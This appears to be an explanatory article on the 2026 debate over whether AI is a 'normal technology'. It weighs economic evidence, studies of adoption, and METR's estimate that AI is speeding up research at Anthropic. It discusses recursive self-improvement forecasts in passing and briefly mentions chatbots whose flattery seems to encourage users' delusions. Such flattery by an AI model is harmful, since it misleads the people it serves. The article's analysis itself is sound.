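# Richard Hanania's argument that AI looks more like a normal technology

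## What Hanania argued

In November 2026, the American political commentator Richard Hanania argued that the people who forecast rapid improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) have been right, but that transformative effects such as faster economic growth and mass job loss have not appeared. He concluded that AI looks more like a normal technology.

In this debate, "normal technology" has the meaning that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, gave it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as normal. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, which they find in both utopian and dystopian writing. As Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they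 did not call AI boring or unimportant. So a person can call AI normal and still expect it to change most workplaces eventually, as electricity did over decades while people stayed in charge of it.

### What would count as a transformative effect

Hanania argues that AI's capability has risen sharply but its diffusion has lagged, so the economy looks much as it did. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households, including the reorganisation of work around it. A model might draft a sound contract in a test without changing a law firm's output, because the firm has not bought the model, does not trust it, or has a partner who rereads every line anyway.

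Economists look for AI's effects mainly in three figures. GDP growth is the yearly percentage rise in the inflation-adjusted value of what an economy produces. Small differences matter a lot because growth compounds. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing at 10% doubles in a little over seven. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so GDP growth is roughly the growth in hours worked plus the growth in labour productivity. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one. The labour force includes only people who are working or looking for work, so someone who stops looking is no longer counted.

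Hanania's claim that the effects have not appeared is two claims, one about faster growth and one about mass job loss. Each needs its own evidence because either effect can occur without the other. If firms use AI to make the same goods with 10% fewer hours of work, labour productivity rises by 11%, GDP does not change, and unemployment rises unless the displaced workers find other jobs. If the firms instead keep all their workers and make 10% more goods, GDP rises by 10% and nobody loses a job.

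Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published economic scenarios that give some idea of how big an effect would have to be. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) lists them as a "modest" case with growth of 2.4% a year, a "substantial" one with 5.4% and an "extreme" one with 15.4%. At those rates an economy doubles in about 29, 13 and 5 years. The extreme case also has 12% unemployment, and 18% among workers in "cognitive" jobs.

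According to the same article, the US economy was growing by roughly 5% a year in the late 1990s, and about one point of that came from broadband. Since broadband is a very normal technology, a few years of growth near 5% would not by itself show that AI is something else, though it would be very good news. A decade of 15% annual growth would show that AI is not a normal technology.

### The two camps

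The economist Tom Cunningham has collected forecasts of AI's economic impact and sorted the forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the two groups disagree widely even when they have an incentive to agree, which suggests that the disagreement may come from beliefs each side held before AI came into it. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) gives examples of what insiders expect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of 10–15% growth a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay "Situational Awareness", has written that the coming decade could see 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, also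 expects upheaval. Most economists are on the other side, and their best-known allies in computer science are Narayanan and Kapoor.

Hanania agrees with the insiders about capability and with the economists about what has happened to the economy so far. Narayanan and Kapoor might not welcome this compromise. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*.

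Many other people hold a similar combination of beliefs. Moll and Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable guess. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public, found a milder version of the same pattern. The median respondent in every group expects substantial advances in capability by 2030 and GDP growth of 2.5% a year, only half a percentage point above the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically project for the medium run.

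A Forecasting Research Institute survey from spring 2026 had similar results. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*, reports that about 80% of each group surveyed expected the world to change little between 2026 and the end of 2030. The two surveys questioned much the same sorts of people, so they should not count as independent evidence. There is also some reason to discount them, because Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated recent AI progress more than anyone else. People who were too cautious about AI's capabilities may also be too cautious about its effects. Still, the surveys show that believing in rapid progress is compatible with believing in ordinary growth, and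 that many informed people believe both.

Hanania has also written about a future in which AI does have large effects. In *Humans Were Never in Control* (21 November 2026), subtitled "Stop demanding the impossible", he disagreed with the journalist Kelsey Piper. She had imagined AI going well and GDP rising a hundredfold or even a thousandfold, but worried that most people would still have little to look forward to. A hundredfold rise would take about 187 years at 2.5% annual growth, or about 32 years at the 15.4% in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

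### The missing premise

Written out in steps, the argument of the normal-technology essay goes like this:

1. People who forecast rapid improvement in AI capability have been right.
2. Faster growth and mass job loss have not appeared.
3. Therefore AI looks more like a normal technology.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims that forecasting records and economic statistics can more or less settle. Step 3 is an inference that requires an additional premise, such as that if AI were not a normal technology, its effects would have been visible by now.

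The same economic figures can be strong evidence that AI is normal or almost none, depending on this extra premise about when the upheaval was supposed to start. Suppose a reader starts out giving even odds to "normal" and "not normal". If AI is normal, figures that show no upheaval in late 2026 are just what one would expect, so their probability might be 95%. If AI is *not* normal, their probability might be 25%, because a truly abnormal technology would probably have affected the economy already. By Bayes' rule, the reader should then move from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.25), or about 79%, in favour of "normal". But if the upheaval was never due before the 2030s, the 25% might instead be 90%, and the reader should move only from 50% to about 51%. These numbers are only illustrations.

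The predictions that Moll and Imas collected are mostly for the later date. Aschenbrenner was writing about a decade and Douglas about the 2030s, so an ordinary 2026 contradicts neither. It is evidence against the prediction of an economic explosion within a year or two of capable AI, and against the looser popular idea that a machine will quickly replace workers once it can do their job.

Moll and Imas share Hanania's doubts about explosive growth, but they base theirs on how economies grow, and they expect AI to affect GDP with "long and variable lags". If they are right about the lags, we should have expected the 2026 figures to show little effect, and those figures are little evidence of what kind of technology AI is. One can accept Hanania's conclusion for their reasons and still think his inference is weak.

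In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) gives a different reason to doubt the premise. Theahura argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will keep acquiring capabilities until it can do everything a human can do, and do it better, which would leave no jobs for humans. On this view, the number of jobs lost so far is a poor guide to future losses, since people may keep their jobs while AI still has gaps in its abilities and lose them once those gaps close. The position is coherent, but someone who holds it can explain away any number of years with few job losses, so they have to say what evidence would count against it.

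Hanania grants that AI models are impressive and looks at what has followed. This mainly rules out the explanation that AI has had no economic effects simply because the systems are not very good. If that were the reason, the absence of effects would not be evidence of what good systems might do. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related point in a different way in 2025, when they warned that readers who had moved closer to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed them might not have understood it.

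But granting rapid progress also makes the missing premise harder to defend, because faster progress means the newest capabilities have had less time to show up in GDP. Todd found that AI moved faster than almost everyone expected over the 18 months to October 2026, so firms have had less than two years to find a use for a good part of what the systems can now do.

Hanania could fairly reply that chatbots have been in wide use since late 2022, and that even the older models could do a good deal of office work. If AI were going to upend the economy, one might expect to see at least the first signs in the occupations and industries that adopted it early. This weaker premise is easier to believe than the claim that the whole upheaval should be over by now. It is also easier to test, because we can check it against detailed data on productivity and hiring rather than the headline GDP figure.

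The premise also becomes more plausible every year. Ordinary growth in 2026 is only weak evidence against a forecast of doublings in the 2030s, but 2.5% growth in 2035, with AI systems far better than today's, would be strong evidence against it.

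## The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, mostly for reasons unrelated to how good the models are. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they divide the path from a new idea to an economic effect into four stages and argue that something slows each one.

1. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.
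2. Innovation is the building of products and applications with those methods.
3. Adoption is the decision of a person, a team or a firm to use a product.
4. Diffusion follows as adoption spreads, and for a disruptive technology it may require changes to the structure of firms, to social norms and to the law.

For a legal research tool, the invention would be the language model, and the innovation would be a product that finds relevant judgments and checks its own citations. Adoption would start when a few lawyers tried it. Diffusion would cover everything after that, including what firms charge for research that once took an hour and now takes five minutes, and what they do with their junior lawyers. Most AI news is about invention, which money and computing power can speed up. The same reviewer notes that buying more Nvidia chips can't speed up the later stages.

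### What slows each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new methods have arrived quickly. Their doubts begin with innovation, because building a useful application often means releasing it and learning from what goes wrong. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, took a few hours to become better at chess than any human by playing against itself, where mistakes were harmless. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data for improving the software, but this took more than two decades. Mistakes on the road can kill people, so developers could make each round of driving only somewhat more ambitious than the last.

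Office work is less dangerous, but organisations depend on a lot of knowledge that nobody has written down, so an AI system may have to learn it on the job, industry by industry and sometimes firm by firm. Privacy rules and ordinary caution also limit what data a firm will share with an AI company.

According to *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay on the blog Second Thoughts, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. This has not held up well for AI models in general, since the rapid progress that Todd documented did not wait for hospitals and law firms to absorb the earlier models. It is still plausible for applications in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. *Lab vs. Life* also mentions that an AI extremely good at one kind of task might get around this limit by picking up general skills that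 let it advance elsewhere without much feedback. Progress in programming is weak evidence about whether this will happen, because programming is more like chess than like driving in that a computer can run and check code in seconds.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues had compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still used simple statistical techniques that are decades old, partly because it is hard to foresee how a more complicated model will fail. The health-software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already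 prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis. Regulators, such as the US agency that approves medical devices, slow adoption further, often for good reason.

These examples show that a good test result can mislead, and that cautious institutions know it. They are weaker evidence about today's systems because they come from an older generation of AI. Institutions may also have kept using old statistical techniques because the newer methods did not predict people's behaviour much better.

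For the last stage, Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is electricity, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, electric power did little for measured productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft, and belts from the shaft drove the machines, which had to stand wherever the shaft ran. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor changed only the source of power. The large gains came when owners gave the machines their own motors and laid out the building to suit the flow of production. They also had to organise the work differently and change how they hired and trained people. Nobody knew how to do all this until firms in many industries had experimented with it.

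By this analogy, a law firm that gives every lawyer a chatbot has only replaced the engine. The gains would come later, when the firm works out how to organize itself when research and first drafts cost almost nothing.

The analogy isn't perfect. Factory owners had to put up new buildings and scrap working machinery, whereas software reaches a firm in minutes. An AI system can also help plan the reorganisation it requires, which a dynamo could not. But better planning does not remove every obstacle. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though the enormous costs of not modernising have become apparent. They also repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it back.

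### What "normal" does not mean

The essay's title confused many people, and much of the guide is meant to clear that up. Narayanan and Kapoor write that in an ideal world they would have called it "AI as Technology". They kept "normal" to signal an alternative to the view that AI is an exception to everything we know about technology.

They think AI is important, and they place their expectations for its effect on labour towards the aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject. In the future they describe, AI is far more advanced than it is today, and people spend more and more of their working time controlling AI systems. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan summed up the future of work as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same."

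They do not think AI's effects are predictable either. Cars and social media changed society in ways that nobody could have worked out from the technology alone. By September 2025, AI companions and "AI psychosis", a name for delusions that flattering chatbots seem to encourage, had surprised most observers, and the large-scale election manipulation that many people had predicted had not happened. They think technical progress is easier to forecast than its social effects, and cite the 2021 predictions of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, as an example.

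"AI is normal technology" is meant as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. Both critics of AI and people who expect superintelligence have objected to the recommendation. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on AI in education, Audrey Watters (2026) treats calling AI normal as a rhetorical choice that critics should refuse.

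Narayanan and Kapoor summarize their thesis as the claim that a long chain of causes connects a rise in AI capability to an effect on society. They say benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so people have many chances to shape the result. The guide calls this "a very weak claim", and Narayanan and Kapoor consider anyone who accepts it to hold the thesis.

Someone could accept every step in the chain and still think that AI will get through them all in five years. The prediction that it will take decades is a separate and much stronger claim, which depends on the history of earlier technologies and on how fast people are adopting AI.

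### Why fast progress does not refute the thesis

If the later stages take most of the time, faster invention brings the effects only slightly sooner. Suppose a company needs two years to develop a diagnostic system, and hospitals then need eight years to approve it, buy it and reorganise their work around it. If better AI cuts the development time to one year, patients benefit after nine years instead of ten. This hypothetical case shows why Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view.

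The two have kept to this position as AI systems have improved. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released the prompt or the code, or reported checking whether the agents had copied existing programs. Even so, they counted the experiment as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. If people wrote the prompt, they still did much of the work in the innovation stage.

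A day earlier, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor had restated the diffusion argument without weakening it. They wrote that before a new capability affects the labour market, companies have to build products, change how their staff work and deal with regulation. They accept that agents have become much more capable, but still expect the effects to be slow.

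AI that improves itself is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement, eventually producing models so capable that calculations about what AI cannot do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. In September 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere close to such a loop. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. The concession is sensible, but it suggests they are not completely sure the bottlenecks are external.

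*is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Narayanan said he would also significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. This is consistent with the advice to ignore breakthroughs because "out of the box" refers to how much development the assistant needs. An assistant that could handle a stranger's email, travel and bills with no special development would have skipped most of the innovation stage, which would show that general capability can replace the slow work of building each application. On this test, the work needed to make a new model useful in a particular job is more informative than the model's exam results.

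Narayanan and Kapoor make two other testable predictions. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They are also turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early-warning system for capabilities that could have transformative effects. They think reaching such capabilities is necessary for those effects but may not be enough.

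### How quickly people are adopting AI

If people are already adopting AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies, the prediction that adoption will take decades is less likely to be right. The two sides can look at the same figures and disagree about whether they weaken the prediction.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. It found that 40% of US adults were using generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in August 2024. But most of them used it infrequently, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. With a gain of about 25% in each of those hours, that would raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. At the same gain per hour, people would have to use AI for 40% of their working time to raise productivity by 10%.

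The survey also compared AI with the personal computer. AI had reached 40% of adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while the PC had reached 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each, and that PCs were expensive while anyone can try a chatbot for free. They suggested that AI adoption might even be slower than PC adoption if measured differently.

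The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* objects that the PC is the wrong comparison, because social media, search engines and smartphones are more like AI and took off in years, not decades. It also objects that a survey of adults leaves out business use and API use, where a company's own software calls the model directly, and probably misses the heaviest individual users.

The first objection is weaker than it seems. Phones and social media spread quickly through people's private lives, and joining Facebook rarely required reorganising a company. Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with slower changes that do require companies to reorganise.

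The objection about measurement is stronger, and it has become stronger since 2024. The share of work hours is a reasonable measure of AI use when a person talks to a chatbot, but it works badly for an agent that runs alone all night, because the agent takes up hardly any human hours and a survey of adults would barely register its work. If agents now do a lot of work without supervision, the 2024 method would understate how much firms use AI, perhaps by a large margin. Even then, casual use by 40% of adults would be a long way from a reorganised economy.

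Narayanan and Kapoor added more evidence in the guide, under the slogan "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but what matters is how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

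The use of thinking models then rose dramatically when OpenAI's GPT-5 release began choosing the model for the user automatically. One product change removed an obstacle that most users had not got past in a year. Some barriers to diffusion may be like this, while others may be more like those in air traffic control.

Their medical example supports their case better. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and about 12% in 2024. At one percentage point a year, it would take another 38 years to reach half of all doctors. That is not a forecast, because new technologies rarely spread in a straight line and AI has improved a lot since 2024. But the survey does show that headline adoption figures can mix trivial uses with serious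 ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Netflix or Spotify. Instagram, like other social networks, was not much use until other people joined, Netflix charged a subscription, and Spotify at first required an invitation. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users, though doubling in a year is slow only compared with those first two months. Still, they are right that two months is too short for people to change how they work, which is the part of diffusion the argument concerns.

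They grant that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and they think it explains why AI *feels* so fast. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the idea of the internet while prices fell and websites multiplied. Now people can use a new capability as soon as they hear of it, so they constantly have to decide whether to, and mostly they decide not to.

Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology studies, described the adoption of generative AI to date as "totally normal, and boring even" in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a November talk to historians that he published in his newsletter How to Think About Technology. Drawing on several decades of sociology, he presents adoption as a social process of spreading information and learning. Hype gets people to experiment. Early adopters show others what is possible, and the others try it and keep what works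 for them. Most people wait until a tool is obviously useful, well understood and cheap enough. When managers force a tool on their staff, Vinsel treats the managers as the ones deciding to adopt it. He also says we already know that AI tools are useful for historical research.

Vinsel explains convincingly why adoption takes time, but not how much. People learned about smartphones from early adopters too, and smartphones took off within years. Adoption can be normal in his sense and still happen much faster than electrification did.

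### Where Hanania agrees and differs

Hanania's picture of 2026 is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. All three accept that AI capability has risen quickly, and they attribute the lack of large economic effects to slow diffusion. When people from the *AI 2027* side asked Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 what the world would look like in 2027, the two answered that it would look pretty much like 2025.

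Hanania infers what sort of technology AI is from the effects that have not appeared, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor infer from how earlier technologies spread that those effects should not have appeared yet. Their argument therefore doesn't need the premise that an abnormal technology would have had visible effects by now. But an uneventful 2026 does little to confirm their theory, since many of their opponents expected one too.

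Hanania's conclusion also places AI in a category of normal technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they say explicitly that they are not dividing technologies into normal and abnormal ones. If growth rose to 5% for a few years, Hanania might have to reconsider, while Narayanan and Kapoor could see it as the result of firms finally reorganising around something as important as electricity.

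Their thesis is also broader than his, because it includes the claim that people can keep control of advanced AI without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. They defend that claim with largely separate arguments, and they allow that a person can accept the economic part of the thesis and doubt the rest. Thompson, for example, agrees with them that AI will affect the labour market slowly, but he thinks its risks are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary action by governments. Hanania's evidence about growth and jobs is relevant only to the economic part.

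## The case that the large effects are still to come

People who expect AI to transform the economy can accept Hanania's description of 2026 in full. They think the large effects will start only when AI passes a threshold, and that growth and unemployment will look fairly ordinary until then.

There are two arguments that the large effects are still to come, and a person can accept either one alone. The first is that people stay in demand as long as AI can do only part of their work. The second is that AI could speed up its own development at AI companies well before most other firms have reorganised around it.

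### Why jobs could last until late

Suppose an accountant needs ten hours to prepare a set of accounts, and AI takes over nine of those hours. Each accountant can then prepare ten sets in the time one used to take. If lower prices lead clients to order ten times as many sets, firms need as many accountants as before. If clients order only three times as many, firms need 30% as many accountants. Once AI does the last hour of work too, firms need no accountants, however many sets clients order.

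So partial automation can leave employment where it was, but it doesn't have to. What usually saves the national figures is that displaced workers find other jobs that still need people. theahura argues that full automation removes this way out, and gives a short proof by induction with three premises:

1. There are some number of jobs.
2. If AI does a job better than a human, AI will end up doing it.
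3. AI can do everything better than a human.

If AI creates no new jobs, it eventually does all the existing ones. If it does create some, the same premises imply that it will take those too, and any created after them. The car transformed transport without changing how baristas make coffee, but theahura thinks AI is different because it is fully general.

The reasoning is valid, so the conclusion is true if the premises are. theahura mostly defends the third premise, and suggests closing any remaining gap by paying enough people to record themselves doing a task, then adding the recordings to the next training run. theahura says less about the second premise, which seems weaker because firms care about cost as well as quality. If computing power is scarce, firms may earn more by using it for the most valuable work and leaving the rest to people, even where AI would do that better too. Economists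 call this comparative advantage. It protects jobs but not necessarily wages, since few employers would pay a person much more than the AI costs. theahura expects anything AI can do to become extremely cheap, in which case this protection would be worth little.

theahura also grants that customers will always want some things because a human made them, but compares that market to souvenirs for honeymooners. This looks too small if it includes childcare, live sport and the clergy.

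The induction gives no dates, and it does not show that AI will reach the threshold in every job at once. AI might master translation in one year and bookkeeping three years later, in which case job losses would appear one occupation at a time. For employment to hold up almost everywhere and then collapse, AI would have to gain the abilities it lacks in most jobs at about the same time. The argument about AI research gives a reason to think that might happen.

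### How AI could speed up its own development

The researcher Tom Davidson breaks the automation of AI research into a loop. In the version that Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sets out, it has three steps:

1. A more capable model does more of the work of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. This extra labour raises the total research effort, which also depends on computing power.
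3. The extra effort produces a more capable model, and the loop starts again.

If each pass through the loop raises capability enough to make the next pass faster, progress accelerates even if the company adds no chips. People in the field call this an intelligence explosion. If each pass adds less than the one before, progress speeds up only temporarily.

The loop can run for some time without showing up in GDP. An AI company can use a new model before it sells it, and it doesn't have to wait for hospitals and law firms to change how they operate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies also run their models with far more computing power than the public can. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Even if a few thousand researchers became several times more productive,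 national output would barely change at first.

To raise the pace of AI progress, researchers' labour has to rise by a much larger factor. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better methods, so their growth rates add. Suppose each normally supplies half of the growth. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

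Finding those methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, and the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that doubling progress would take four to nine times the labour. A July 2026 note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, gives a guess of about 3.5 times. These estimates depend heavily on the model used, and nobody knows which model is right.

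The loop could stall at any of its steps. If AI can write code ten times faster than a person but can't judge which experiments are worth running, human researchers become the bottleneck. Computing power could be the bottleneck instead, because a team can't test ten times as many ideas on the same number of chips. Better judgement would partly make up for this by wasting fewer experiments.

Davidson points out that some methods may also work only in very large training runs, so researchers can't discover them until they have bigger clusters of chips. Researchers also find the easy improvements first. Cotra notes that faster progress uses these up sooner, so AI has to add more and more labour just to maintain the new pace.

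Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if the feedback loop never accelerated.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, and that most of the speed-up now came from AI.

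Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

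The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. A chart from METR that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reproduced in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) shows Anthropic's score rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied its method of analysis, and it got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said the lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Overall, METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

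The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and usually a checkable answer. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found a similar limit when it looked for acceleration in AI generally. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures, but those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, which AI companies had deliberately targeted. Faster gains on these measures are weaker evidence of progress in work whose results are hard to check, which includes a great deal of paid work.

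Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did not want confidential information to speed up other developers. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the redacted material included signs that progress might be continuously accelerating. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

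METR's record gives some reason to trust that judgement. In May, METR (2026) criticised similar evidence, a survey of Anthropic's staff, for its small sample and its framing, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In that case, the evidence suggested that research automation was still far off, so METR does not seem to have lowered its standards for one side.

Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already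 crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but called this very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a part when the speed-up began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

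One possible cause of Anthropic's speedup is a training method that it adopted later than OpenAI did. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to explain that change. Anthropic had a single speedup of similar size in late 2025, which might have come from adopting the same method a year later. This fits METR's view that other causes mattered at the start. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, so a doubling that lasts for a year need not involve AI doing the research.

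A single big release could account for some of the rest. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user redrew METR's chart and found that the points fit a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. The unreleased models in METR's data make it hard to argue that the jump was the only change.

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, then changed his mind. His later post, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even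 if AI's contribution stayed the same.

Davidson argues that labour has already doubled the pace of progress without more computing power, so theories that a shortage of chips would stop the loop early must be wrong. If Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, the doubling is much weaker evidence against those theories. Davidson still considers a shortage plausible later on, and thinks the evidence for an intelligence explosion "could go either way".

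The figures for how much AI helps each researcher are the weakest part of the case. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them 12 times faster by October 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that earlier in the year they had said about 2 times for one model and 4 times for Mythos, when Greenblatt's own estimate was about 1.6. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made researchers even 7 times faster, Anthropic would do better to fire 98% of them than to give up its best models, a trade that few people there seem likely to accept.

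OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. From this, Tadepalli calculates a speed-up of about 1.3 times per researcher but only 1.10 to 1.12 times overall, though he expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. But GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, so these estimates leave out whatever researchers had gained from AI up to that point.

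As a rough check, multiplying Tadepalli's 1.12 by the 1.24 from extra experiments gives about 1.4. That happens to match METR's estimate with all developers included, but it is well short of the main estimate of 1.9. If the main estimate is right, either AI or a better training method probably contributed more than Tadepalli's calculation allows. The redacted evidence might show which. The public evidence supports a real speed-up with AI as a substantial cause, but not a figure as exact as 80%.

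### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which uses two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI that a company would choose on its own over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is a "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. All the forecasters now think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that the broader AI will arrive before 2028. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

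They took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times, and then estimated the date of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
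| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods behind them are not independent. Most start from METR's estimate, Anthropic's data or reports from staff, so an error in those sources would move several dates at once. The forecasters also admit they published in a hurry and may have made mistakes in the modelling.

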